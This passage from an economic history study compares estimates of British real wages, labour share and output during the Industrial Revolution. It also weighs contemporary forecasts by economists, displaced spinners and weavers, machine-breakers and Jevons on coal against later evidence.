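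### Four estimates of pay and two of output

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives four estimates of how much real consumption earnings rose between 1780 and 1840. The last column shows what a wage of 10 shillings a week in 1780 would have become by 1840 under each estimate, at 1780 prices.

| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 | 10 shillings becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
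| Feinstein | 12% | 11s 2d |
| Allen | 18% | 11s 10d |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 13s 6d |
| Clark | 46.5% | 14s 8d |

Allen's figure combines Feinstein's money wages with Allen's own price index. Even Clark estimates growth of only about 0.6 per cent a year, so a worker would hardly have noticed the improvement from one year to the next.

Historians usually compare these figures with output per worker. Allen estimated that it grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, nearly four times Feinstein's 12 per cent for pay, and Carl Benedikt Frey repeated both numbers in his 2019 book *The Technology Trap*. Crafts recalculated the growth in output per worker from the same sources and got 39 per cent, with growth of 0.38 per cent a year up to 1830 and 1.45 per cent a year in the 1830s. The new annual estimates of national output that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015 imply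 38.4 per cent.

If pay had risen as fast as output per worker, the man on 10 shillings would have earned about 13s 11d by 1840. On Feinstein's figures he received less than a third of that increase, on Humphries and Weisdorf's nearly all of it, and on Clark's slightly more than all of it.

Much of the long rise in yearly income that Humphries and Weisdorf estimate came from working more days. They write that any gains for working people probably required longer working years. Allen notes that he did not adjust output per worker for the longer year, so part of the growth in that series may also come from people working more. If yearly earnings rose largely because people worked more days, Mill's doubt that machinery had lightened anyone's toil was reasonable.

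### Allen's explanation of the pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, starts with the pessimistic figures and asks why output and pay parted company for a generation and then came back together. His growth rates, in per cent a year, are these:

| Years | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

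The pause itself is the period from 1800 to 1830. Other historians had blamed it on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws. Allen thought he could explain the main trend without them, using a model in which capital was scarce.

In the model, new technology makes each worker more productive, as though the workforce had grown. Allen estimates that technology increased this effective workforce by 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 and by 1.3 per cent a year from 1801 to 1830. A larger effective workforce needs more equipment, and more houses, streets and drains in the towns where the new jobs are. Employers could not easily replace this capital with labour. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 for 1810. At that value, if capital per effective worker falls by 2 per cent, the return on capital rises by about 10 per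 cent relative to the price of effective labour. The total income of capital owners then rises by about 8 per cent relative to that of workers, even though there is less capital per effective worker.

So profits rose. Allen's profit rate goes from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to 15 per cent early in the nineteenth and over 20 per cent in the middle. Household budgets indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so all investment had to come from landlords and capitalists. From the historical data he estimated how much they saved:

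investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × national income

On Allen's figures, profits took 25.9 per cent of national income in 1800 and land rents 18.3 per cent, so the formula gives investment of 7.6 per cent of national income. By 1840 profits took 38.5 per cent and rents 12.5 per cent, which gives investment of 9.3 per cent. In this account, rising inequality increased investment, which slowly made up the shortage of capital and eventually stopped inequality from rising. By about the middle of the century capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and from then on wages rose with output. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose 90 per cent and real wages 123 per cent.

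Allen also used the model to compare Marx's explanation of stagnant wages with that of Malthus, who thought that population would grow whenever wages rose and push them down again. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, there was no economic growth and no change in inequality, so the technical progress that Marx had blamed was necessary for the pause. When he kept technical progress but removed population growth, wages rose with output and the pause disappeared, as Malthus would have expected. But after 1860 wages rose even though the population grew as fast as before, because by then there was enough capital for the growing workforce.

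The model's fit may be weaker evidence than Allen claims. He chose its parameters to match the shares of income going to labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, and he treats its success in the years between as independent support. But the low elasticity of substitution, on which his explanation depends, comes from those same shares. In his figures, labour's share falls by ten percentage points between the two dates. If it did not fall, the calculation would give a different result. Allen did recalibrate the model on Clark's wage index, and reports that it worked almost as well and still produced a pause, though a weaker one.

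### Crafts on the labour share

Crafts accepts Allen's wage data and disputes what Allen did with them. He works from the formula that makes the labour share equal to the real product wage divided by output per worker. If one knows the share in a base year, only the growth of the two quantities since then matters. Crafts takes 55.8 per cent for 1800, which is Allen's own average for the 1790s. With 1770 as 100, the real product wage went from 104.2 in 1800 to 139.8 in 1840, and output per worker from 113.8 to 143.9. So the share in 1840 was:

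55.8 × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.264 = 59.2 per cent

Allen used real consumption earnings, because no suitable annual index of output prices existed when he wrote. These went from 109.3 to 127.1, so the same sum gives:

55.8 × (127.1 ÷ 109.3) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 55.8 × 1.163 ÷ 1.264 = 51.3 per cent

Workers' share rises by more than three points with one measure of pay and falls by more than four with the other. The money wages are identical, so the whole difference comes from prices. Between 1800 and 1840 the general price of British output fell about 13 per cent relative to the cost of what workers bought. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, but Britain exported a great deal of it, and working families spent most of their money on food and rent. Senior argued similarly in 1830 that machinery raises wages only in terms of the goods it makes. Foreign customers also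 received part of the gain. The price of British exports relative to imports fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, on an index where 1880 is 100, so the same quantity of exports bought little more than half as many imports.

Crafts uses the right measure for the labour share, since the formula follows from the definition. Allen's finding of a pause in living standards still holds, because a worker in 1840 could not buy more bread just because his employer's cloth had fallen in price. By Crafts's own figures, real consumption earnings rose 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose 44 per cent.

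Allen anticipated the objection. He also calculated the shares in current prices, which avoids choosing a price index, and found that labour's share fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. He concluded that changes in relative prices could not account for the whole shift. This check depends on Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's old series for national income in current prices, which Allen had revised to fit Feinstein's wages. Broadberry and colleagues have since produced a new series.

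The dispute also depends on the output figures. Allen estimates that output per worker grew 0.63 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830, while Crafts estimates 0.31 per cent, which leaves a smaller gap between output and wages. Applying Crafts's formula to consumption earnings, the less favourable measure for workers, gives a labour share of 55.9 per cent in 1820, almost the same as in 1800. The share then falls to 51.3 per cent in 1840 and returns to 56.1 per cent by 1850. In Allen's published series, it has already fallen to 48.3 per cent by 1820. The revision of output therefore explains most of the disagreement for 1820, and the choice of price index explains most of it for 1840.

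Crafts gathers other estimates of labour's share, which put Allen's 2009 series on its own. The figures are percentages of national income:

| Estimate | About 1800 | About 1840 | About 1860 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen, 2009 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Crafts, with product wages | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Crafts's formula, with consumption earnings | 55.8 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Clark, 2010 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
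| Allen, from social tables, 2019 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 |

Social tables are contemporaries' lists of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. The ones Allen analysed, from 1798, 1846 and 1867, show hardly any fall in labour's share. This seems to me strong evidence against a big drop, because it comes from a different kind of source and from the historian who had argued for the drop in *Engels' pause* ten years earlier. Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share fell to under 60 per cent in the early stages of industrialisation, its lowest point in six centuries, and recovered to about 65 per cent by 1850. They call this a more nuanced version of Engels' pause.

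Crafts also chose the wage series least favourable to his case. Clark's series, or Humphries and Weisdorf's, would have given labour a still higher share by the middle of the nineteenth century. His figures do show something like a pause, but in the late eighteenth century, when labour's share fell from 61.0 per cent in 1770 to 55.8 per cent in 1800.

On Crafts's figures, capitalists' share of national income rose from 17.2 per cent in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, and their rate of profit rose from 9.8 to 16.9 per cent. The landowners' share of income fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in the capitalists' share. If Crafts is right, industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landowners, rather than workers as Engels believed.

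In the journal version of the paper, *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Crafts again concluded that pay grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830.

### Population

Even if productivity grew slowly, wages should have risen a little more than they did. Crafts and Mills attribute the shortfall to population growth. They fitted a statistical model to English births, deaths and earnings from 1570 to 1850, and used it to estimate how fast the population could grow without pushing wages down. They estimate that this limit rose from 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 to 1.5 per cent afterwards, because technology was improving faster.

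Population growth reached that new limit around the end of the Napoleonic Wars. People were marrying earlier, and fewer were dying of smallpox and typhus. When Crafts and Mills ran the model again without these changes, real wages grew 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of the actual 0.15, which would nearly have doubled them. Without the improvement in technology, the same population growth would have cut wages to 12 per cent of their 1780 level by 1840. Crafts and Mills say this second result is unrealistic, since people would have died or stopped having children long before then, but it gives an idea of how strongly population growth pushed wages down.

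Crafts concluded in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021) that slow wage growth may even count as a good outcome in the circumstances. The argument has two weak points. First, Crafts and Mills admit that their model leaves out any effect of population on invention. A larger population might have produced more inventions, or cheap labour might have discouraged employers from buying machines. Second, the wage growth figure of 0.15 per cent comes from Feinstein's earnings, which they join to Humphries and Weisdorf's series at 1770. Clark's figures would leave much less slow growth to explain.

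Allen's model, like Crafts and Mills's account, implies that wages would have kept up with output if the population had not grown. Allen attributes the lag to new workers arriving faster than owners could save to equip them, which shifted income towards profits. Crafts and Mills's explanation does not include capital, so it does not require profits to rise.

### What wage series leave out

In her 2026 Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, Sarah O'Connor thinks the wage dispute is the wrong place to look for lessons. She points out that the data are patchy and that wages were set in a country without universal suffrage or a modern welfare state. Her main objection is that the figures miss how work changed. She quotes the historian E. P. Thompson, who wrote that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were over things that no cost-of-living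 series includes: health, hours, child labour, security and independence.

She is right about the weavers, for example. A hand-loom weaver who took a job in a mill might have earned more but lost control over when he worked, and a wage series would record only the first change. Averages also hide the largest losses. According to figures that Crafts quotes, weavers earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 in 1805 and 75 again in 1830, while the national average barely moved. O'Connor recalls Sissy in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who cannot tell her schoolmaster whether a nation with fifty millions of money is prosperous unless she knows "who had got the money, and whether any of it was mine".

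The labour share partly answers the first half of Sissy's question, but no national series can answer the second. Such series are still useful for judging forecasts, because Ricardo, Marx and Engels made claims about pay, profits and rent for whole classes, and aggregate figures are the proper test of those claims. Historians can also measure some of what Thompson listed, such as the length of the working year, and Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates suggest that conditions worsened on this measure.

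### Scoring the economists

The table below compares four forecasts with these estimates. It covers only predictions about incomes and growth, because Engels's predictions of crises and revolution are judged separately.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism | Depends on the series? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ricardo, 1821: machines can hurt workers until savings catch up | Right on Feinstein's and Allen's figures, doubtful on Clark's | None given | "Soon" meant about thirty years | Right about savings, wrong about falling output | Yes |
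| Macaulay, 1830: people in 1930 will live better | Right | Close on population, no figure for living standards | Came true long before 1930 | Doubtful | No |
| Engels, 1845: workers stay poor while owners grow rich | Wrong after 1845 | None given | The pause was ending as he wrote | Fits Allen's figures up to 1845, not Crafts's | Only before 1845 |
| Stationary-state writers: rents rise, profits fall, growth stops | Wrong | None given | No date | Wrong on rent and profit, partly right on population | No |

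The censuses support Macaulay's population forecast. Great Britain had 44.8 million people in 1931, and the two parts of Ireland had 4.2 million in 1926. His prediction about living standards was much safer than it looked. On the Allen series that Crafts uses, real consumption earnings had already risen 30 per cent from their 1830 level by 1850, eighty years before the date he named. His explanation, private effort under a frugal government, has held up less well, since by 1930 Parliament had added old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and council housing.

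The stationary-state writers did worst. They expected profit rates to fall and rising rents to increase land's share of income. Allen and Crafts estimate that profit rates rose, and land's share fell in every series. The allowance that Ricardo and Mill made for imported corn does not explain the error, because land's share had already dropped from 18.3 per cent in 1800 to 12.5 per cent in 1840, and Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws until 1846. These writers did better in expecting population growth to hold wages down, if Crafts and Mills are right about why pay grew so slowly.

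Engels described his own time better than he predicted the next fifty years. According to the pessimistic wage figures, workers had gained very little by 1845, though Crafts would dispute who received the rest of the gains from growth. The average real wage then more than doubled by 1900. This doesn't rule out Engels' later claim that workers outside the factories and the strong craft unions were as badly off as ever, but if they were, a minority must have gained enormously to raise the average that much.

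The choice of series affects the assessment of Ricardo more than that of any other forecaster. He was right that demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital, whichever wage index is used. Capital grew 1.7 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and labour 1.3 per cent; after 1830 the rates were 2.9 and 1.3 per cent. The harm to workers is harder to judge. His example required a machine to reduce total output. As he had suspected, this did not happen on a national scale, and Britain's output grew 1.6 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830. He expected workers to recover through owners' extra savings, much as they do in Allen's model. On Allen's figures, this recovery took about a generation. On Clark's, real day wages rose more than 1 per cent a year from 1800, so the average worker faced no delay.

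## Petitions, parish surveys and trade records of displaced spinners and weavers

Ricardo and Engels made claims about workers as a class, while the spinners and weavers who petitioned Parliament predicted what particular machines would do to their own trades, in places they knew. Surviving petitions, pamphlets and parish replies show that they usually judged their trades better than the people who tried to reassure them. Their predictions about the fate of a whole town or country were less accurate.

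### The spinners' petition of 1780 and the replies

In cotton cloth, the lengthwise threads (the warp) must be strong, while the crosswise threads (the weft) can be softer. Hargreaves's jenny, a hand-turned machine with many spindles, spun weft. Arkwright's water frame spun a harder thread for warps and needed a mill with a water wheel. In September 1779 several thousand people in Lancashire smashed one of the largest of these patent machines and several smaller ones. To calm them, the magistrates and manufacturers of Wigan promised to put their grievances before Parliament.

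*The early English cotton industry* (Daniels, 1920) reviews a petition from cotton spinners that reached the Commons in April 1780, along with the evidence that followed. The spinners blamed the American war, which had closed export markets, and the patent machines, which they said threatened them with total loss of employment. They told a Commons committee that a woman with a single spindle could earn 10 to 15 pence a day sixteen years earlier, but now earned 3 to 5. One person with a patent machine could card, or straighten, as much cotton as nine people working by hand. The spinners also claimed that the machine goods were inferior and would damage the trade.

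The manufacturers admitted that a woman with one spindle now earned only 3 or 4 pence a day, but said she could earn 24 to 30 pence on a jenny. They said that in ten years the cotton manufacture had doubled, the number of looms had trebled and weavers' wages had risen, and that there was work for still more looms. They expected a great expansion and warned that if Parliament restrained the machines, foreign manufacturers would use them instead. The committee turned this evidence into resolutions, which the House passed without opposition.

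The manufacturers were right about the growth of the trade. Cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in 1784–86 to 42 per cent in 1814–16, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collect. The petitioners were wrong about quality, since customers wanted the machine-made cloth. But the hand spinners did lose their employment, and the growth of the trade could not have prevented it. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century. It took 2,000 around 1780 with Samuel Crompton's mule, which combined features of the jenny and the water frame, and 300 by about 1795. Keeping the same number of people spinning for the same hours would have required more than 160 times as much cotton.

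Daniels thinks that the war caused most of the distress in 1780 and that the House had no other reasonable course. That may be a fair account of 1780, but it doesn't address the petitioners' fear about what would happen after the war.

The magistrate Dorning Rasbotham published a reply to the machine-breakers, *Thoughts on the use of machines, in the cotton manufacture* (1780), under the name "a friend of the poor". James Ogden described its argument in his 1783 account of Manchester, part of which appears in *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry* (2017). Weavers had long depended on spinners for yarn, which was so scarce that a weaver sometimes paid the spinner more for weft than his employer allowed him, and dared not complain in case his loom stood idle. Rasbotham told the weavers that jennies would free them from this dependence. He reminded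 them that they had also feared the fly shuttle, which let a weaver throw the shuttle with one hand, and that it had done them no harm. His forecast for weavers held good for about twenty-five years.

Ogden also reassured the jenny spinners that more warps from the water frames would increase demand for their weft. He thought that no water-driven machine could make a thread soft enough to compete with it, and that nobody was likely to try. His argument about demand was sound, and muslin weaving had already borne it out. But he assumed that machines could do no more than the ones he had seen, although Crompton's mule, which could spin both weft and warp, was already in use.

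A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing spinning machines, and Schneider thinks it may be the first proposal of its kind. The booklet may be the fifteen-page *An impartial representation of the case of the poor cotton spinners*, which W. C. and Ralph Mather published at about that date, though its title mentions only "a mode proposed to the legislature for their relief". The idea came back after the Napoleonic Wars. The history site Luddite Bicentenary (2016) reproduces a letter of 1816 whose writer wanted a tax on machine-made goods to put manual labour "on a footing with machinery". He complained that landowners had to support paupers whom the factories neither employed nor helped to support. Parliament never passed such a tax.

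### Warnings from the woollen districts

The cloth workers of Leeds did something rare for the time and showed their arithmetic. Their appeal, which is in the Modern History Sourcebook's *Leeds Woollen Workers Petition, 1786*, concerned machines for scribbling, the first rough combing of wool. They counted 170 of them in the country south-west of the town. Each one, running day and night, did the work of twenty men and needed eight to tend it, so it put twelve out of work:

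170 machines × 12 men = 2,040 men

The petitioners assumed there were about as many machines in all the other directions, which gave them a "full four thousand". They then added one boy from each family who could no longer learn the trade, bringing the total to 8,000.

The signatories' calculation is right only if the amount of cloth stays the same, because cheaper scribbling could lead to more cloth and more work at other stages. They were even more certain that the district would lose population and trade. The population of Leeds instead rose from 53,000 in 1801 to 123,000 in 1831.

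The petitioners were much shrewder about retraining. When told to learn another business, they asked who would feed their families in the meantime, and how they could know that another machine would not take the second trade by the time they had learned it. Many former spinners moved into hand-loom weaving, which power looms later largely replaced.

About eight years later an anonymous writer toured several counties where hand spinning had stopped. The Modern History Sourcebook's *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, reprints extracts from the resulting pamphlet. A wheel cost two shillings, children could use one from the age of five, and a mother with four children could add six or seven shillings a week to her husband's wage. The writer predicted that without this income families would depend on the father alone, and a widow would have to seek parish relief. After visiting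 a mill, the writer calculated that twenty girls there did the work of 2,000 women and children.

The writer argued that cotton was no guide to what would happen in wool. Every parish produced wool, so women in every county could find some to spin, and the villages that lost this work would not be the ones that gained mills. Farm work was a poor substitute for women who were pregnant or nursing. The writer also predicted a "lifeless slatternly race" of young people, for which there is no evidence. But nobody in the 1780s or 1790s gave a better account of who would lose work, where they lived and why they would not find other jobs.

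### What the parishes reported in 1834

Schneider's 2026 study in *Past & Present* compares what observers wrote about women's work at three dates. Its main sources are Arthur Young's tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor, and the answers that parishes gave to the royal commission on the Poor Law, published in 1834. The rest of its more than 200 sources are smaller accounts.

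Around 1770, when spinning employed about 8 per cent of the population, women could easily find work, and Young's notes mention spinning in more than half of the places for which he had information. In 1797 Eden still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834 work was much scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Nineteen per cent, including some that had also reported little or irregular work, called the work seasonal. Several parishes blamed the loss of spinning, although they had not been asked about it.

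The parishes in the 1834 survey may have differed from the places Young visited, so Schneider also compared the places that appear in both. In 1770 only one of them had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By the 1830s none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth said that work was seasonal. Women had spun when the farms did not need them, so when spinning disappeared, many had no work in winter.

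The parish replies are good evidence that spinning work disappeared and that nothing comparable replaced it in the same villages. They are weaker evidence of how many people were unemployed, because a parish that reported "little work" might have had ten idle women or two hundred. Only about a tenth of the parishes in England and Wales replied, and their officers may have had reasons to stress poverty to a commission investigating the cost of relief. Farms were also hiring fewer people in these years, and the replies don't let us separate this from the effect of machines. A woman who spun in 1770 was probably dead by 1834, so the replies are evidence about her granddaughters' chances of finding work rather than her own.

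Schneider estimates the loss in another way. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs created by the new textile machines employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them. Women and children making up about 7.5 per cent of the population would therefore have needed to find other work, and Schneider says that some of them surely found it.

Jane Humphries and Schneider explain why the mills hired so few displaced hand spinners. Factory spinning paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire. Their owners wanted women and children and had little work for husbands. Many struggled to recruit and took orphans from the parishes instead. Families elsewhere had to live on a man's wage before men's wages were high enough to support them, and many turned to the parish for relief,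 as the writer of 1794 had expected. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (Schneider, 2023), an earlier version of the study, finds that the losses probably varied with who was in the household and what other work was nearby.

The harm also came more slowly than the petitioners of 1780 feared. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* reports that in 1791 the jennies at Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary had alarmed the spinners but had not much affected their trade. At Pucklechurch, in Gloucestershire, machines were displacing the less skilled spinners, and the rest had to spin finer thread for the same money. An observer in 1795 could reasonably have said that the alarm had been exaggerated.

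### The weaving boom and the wrong lesson

Cheap yarn needed weavers, and the trade was easy to enter. William Radcliffe, whose memoir of 1828 *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry* (2017) excerpts, called the loom for men and the wheel for women the "common but never-failing resource" of his father's day. Estimates of the number of hand-loom weavers start at 37,000 in 1780, reach 240,000 in 1820 and fall to 43,000 by 1850. Their weekly pay nearly quadrupled between 1770 and 1805 and had fallen all the way back by 1830. The series that Acemoglu and Johnson use allow a comparison with cotton factory workers:

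| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weekly pay | Factory workers | Weekly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 90,000 | 121 pence |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 126,000 | 124 pence |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75 pence | – | – |

Nobody disputes that there was a boom, but a jump from 37,000 weavers to 108,000 in eight years is hard to believe, so the early counts probably differ in whom they include.

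J. L. and Barbara Hammond, historians writing in 1919, thought that the trade boom misled economists. After 1779 Lancashire workers stopped attacking spinning machines, because the growing trade soon employed anyone the machines displaced. The Hammonds wrote that many economists then came to expect machinery to be "similarly painless" in every case. Ricardo's early confidence about machinery dates from these years.

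One flaw in the inference was that the loss of spinning work had been painless only near the looms. Even if every new cotton weaver between 1780 and 1820 had been a displaced spinner, weaving would have absorbed only about 203,000 of the 700,000 people who had once spun, and many of the recruits were farm labourers. Women in Suffolk or Wiltshire lost their spinning work and gained nothing from the weaving boom in Bolton, but economists heard much less about them.

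Second, the cause of the boom could not recur when weaving was mechanised. Spinning had been the slow stage in making cloth, so a faster machine there created work at the next stage, which people still did by hand. When the power loom sped up weaving, the stage before it was already in the factories, and no hand trade of similar size came after it. A forecaster could have seen this difference in advance by asking which job would become the new bottleneck. Someone who relied only on past cases had just the example of spinning, and would have wrongly expected the power loom to create more hand work too.

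The power loom caused only part of the collapse in weavers' pay. Their weekly earnings fell by almost 60 per cent between 1806 and 1820, but in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, against 240,000 hand weavers. Overcrowding in the trade explains more of the early fall. Cunningham describes in *The Industrial Revolution* how high rates drew men off the land until farmers had to raise wages to keep them, and he quotes a writer who found these newcomers willing to weave for less. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, each many times as productive as a hand loom, and they ended any hope that pay would recover. The weavers' claim that machines caused their poverty was premature in 1812 but correct by 1830.

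A parliamentary select committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers who gave evidence had asked for help and had some reason to exaggerate their hardship, but employers and hostile witnesses gave much the same account. The committee favoured legal minimum rates of pay, which the Commons rejected. A royal commission, which included Nassau Senior, followed later in the 1830s, and its final report in 1841 offered no hope for the trade. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, quotes a commissioner who wrote that the weavers' best friends would help them move to "other channels of industry".

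The commissioners' advice was excellent as a forecast. People in the cotton trade were still saying then that few hand looms had stopped, but more than four-fifths of the weavers had gone by 1850. Deaths among old weavers could not account for such a fall in twenty years, so many weavers must have found other work. Thirty years earlier the same advice would have been nearly useless. The historian Duncan Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, found that weavers left the trade slowly until factories in the cotton districts began to expand in the 1820s. The commissioners also left the question from Leeds unanswered, since Parliament paid nobody to learn another trade.

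### What the machine-breakers predicted

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) shows that workers did not always break machines because they expected machinery to cause unemployment. Workers scattered among cottages, with no strike fund, could hardly stop an employer's business except by damaging his property, so they broke frames, burned hayricks and cut cloth from looms to win better pay. The Luddites of Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, who broke stocking frames in 1811–12, were mostly doing this. They attacked old machines as well as new ones, and they made no prediction that can be checked against later events.

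Other crowds targeted particular machines. The Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer, which a family could keep at home, and smashed the larger ones that suited only factories. They seem to have expected factory production to cause the harm, and they were right. Hobsbawm also notes that printers accepted the power press after 1815 and fought only the later typesetting machines, which threatened their skill. Opposition varied with the actual threat, as one would expect if workers judged each machine by its likely effects.

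The largest attack on machinery came in the autumn and winter of 1830, when farm labourers across southern and eastern England broke threshing machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Threshing by hand had been the main winter job for men in many of the same villages where women had lost spinning work. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth measured the spread of the machines by searching newspapers for farm advertisements that mentioned them. Parishes with such advertisements were more likely to riot. Farmers might have bought machines where labour relations were already bad, so Caprettini and Voth also predicted where machines would be from the soil's suitability for wheat, the crop for which the machines worked best. The link with riots remained. But wheat country also had long idle winters and low pay, so this method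 does not perfectly isolate the effect of the machines.

Nobody can check the Swing rioters' forecast against later employment in the usual way, because they acted on it by destroying threshing machines. Hobsbawm thinks they probably destroyed most of the machines in the affected areas. Some farmers left theirs out for the crowd to break, and so many magistrates advised farmers to give up their machines that the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked them.

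### One trade and the whole economy

The Leeds petitioners could correctly forecast the machine's effect on scribbling and still misjudge its effect on the town because the two forecasts required different knowledge. A scribbler knew how much wool a man could prepare in a day and could see what the machine did. He could not know how much more cloth foreigners would buy at a lower price, or what new trades would come to Leeds. The manufacturers understood the market better, but they made the opposite mistake when they treated its growth as an answer to the spinners' complaints.

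Economists still disagree about which of these questions the phrase "technological unemployment" refers to. *What is Technological Unemployment?* (Küsters and Schneider 2025) reviews 153 articles in leading economics journals and finds that most definitions are short and vague. Some writers mean job losses in one occupation, and others mean a rise in the national unemployment rate. Few say how long the unemployment must last. Two economists could therefore accept the same finding about spinners and disagree about whether it shows technological unemployment.

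Schneider groups Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate in economics and the best-known doubter, with scholars who question whether technology has ever caused large-scale, lasting unemployment. These scholars point out that similar alarms in the 1960s were followed by no obvious rise in joblessness. But in a 2015 article that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Mokyr and two co-authors accepted that, by many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. They argued that the problem in the mills was the low quality of the work, not a shortage of it.

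Schneider answers that there was a shortage, and that historians missed it partly because spinners, who often combined work for several employers, left few records. The reply is convincing for the villages. Schneider grants that the case is unusual, because few machines have raised output per worker a hundredfold in a trade that employed one person in twelve. The reply also does not prove mass unemployment across the economy, since the population more than doubled between 1770 and 1851 and most of the additional people made a living. But according to Schneider, women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. An unemployment rate that counted only people looking for work would have missed most of that loss.

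## Numerical projections for coal and investors' bets on railways

The Leeds cloth workers of 1786 estimated job losses by multiplying machines by men. By the middle of the nineteenth century, forecasters had better figures and applied them to larger questions. Railway promoters estimated how many people would ride proposed lines, and an economist worked out how long coal could support Britain's growth. Their forecasts included amounts and often dates, so we can score them more strictly than a forecast like Ricardo's "soon".

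### Jevons's arithmetic

In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could keep growing when its industry ran on a fuel it could not replace. Earlier writers had no reliable figure for national coal output. In 1840 Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on steam engines, wrote that Britain's coalfields would last for many centuries even if it burned 16 million tons a year. The government began collecting returns from the mines in 1854, and the first total was 64.7 million tons, nearly 70 per cent more than McCulloch, Ricardo's opponent on machinery, had estimated that year.

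Jevons had ten years of these returns, which showed average growth of 3.26 per cent a year. Coal use rose and fell with trade, so he also compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and got 3.7 per cent. He settled on 3.5 per cent and applied it to the 83.6 million tons of 1861:

consumption in a later year = 83.6 million tons × 1.035^(years since 1861)

At that rate, consumption grows by 41 per cent in ten years and reaches 5.6 times its starting level in fifty years and 31.2 times in a hundred. That gives 2,607 million tons for 1961. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over a century. A rate of 3.26 per cent would have given about 2,070 million tons for 1961, and 3.7 per cent about 3,160 million.

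Jevons added up the yearly amounts from 1861 to 1970 and got about 100,000 million tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, which was 1,500 feet deeper than any existing mine. Jevons concluded that Britain could "never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed". He calculated the 2,607 million tons for 1961 to show that growth at 3.5 per cent had to stop, not to forecast that year's consumption.

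Jevons forecast that miners would have to dig deeper and fuel would become dearer, perhaps within a lifetime. He expected growth to slow noticeably within a century, and industry to move to countries that still had cheap coal. In the preface to the second edition, he added that the mines would never be empty and that fuel would "never be positively wanting", only expensive. He did not think it mattered much whether Hull's estimate was right. If Britain had half as much coal again, he wrote, the peak would come perhaps one generation later. By his own formula, the extra coal would last only eleven or twelve years.

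Many people hoped that better engines and furnaces would save coal. Jevons pointed to the Scottish iron industry as a counterexample. Blowing hot air into the furnace had cut the coal needed there for a ton of pig iron from seven tons to about two, but output rose from 37,500 tons in 1830 to 1,160,000 tons in 1863, so the coal used in smelting rose from 262,500 tons to 2.32 million. Using a fuel more efficiently can increase the total amount burned, because the product becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. The hot blast doesn't explain all of the Scottish increase, since railways and shipbuilders would have wanted more iron in those years even without it.

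### What happened to British coal

British output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). That is about 287 million of the slightly heavier tons that Jevons used, while his formula gives 500 million for the same year. Output had grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 1861, about one percentage point less than his formula assumed, and after 52 years this left it more than two-fifths below the projection. In 1954 Britain's deep mines produced 217 million tonnes, their peak in the series that *Coal 2013* follows, while Jevons's formula gives about 2,050 million tons for that year.

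Jevons looks much better if we judge him by what he thought likely. He supposed that growth might stop within half a century, and that consumption would by then probably be "three or four times" its level when he wrote. Output peaked 48 years after his book, at 3.4 times its 1861 level. The close match in timing is partly luck, because he had allowed up to a century for the slowdown, but few long-range forecasts of the period were as accurate about size.

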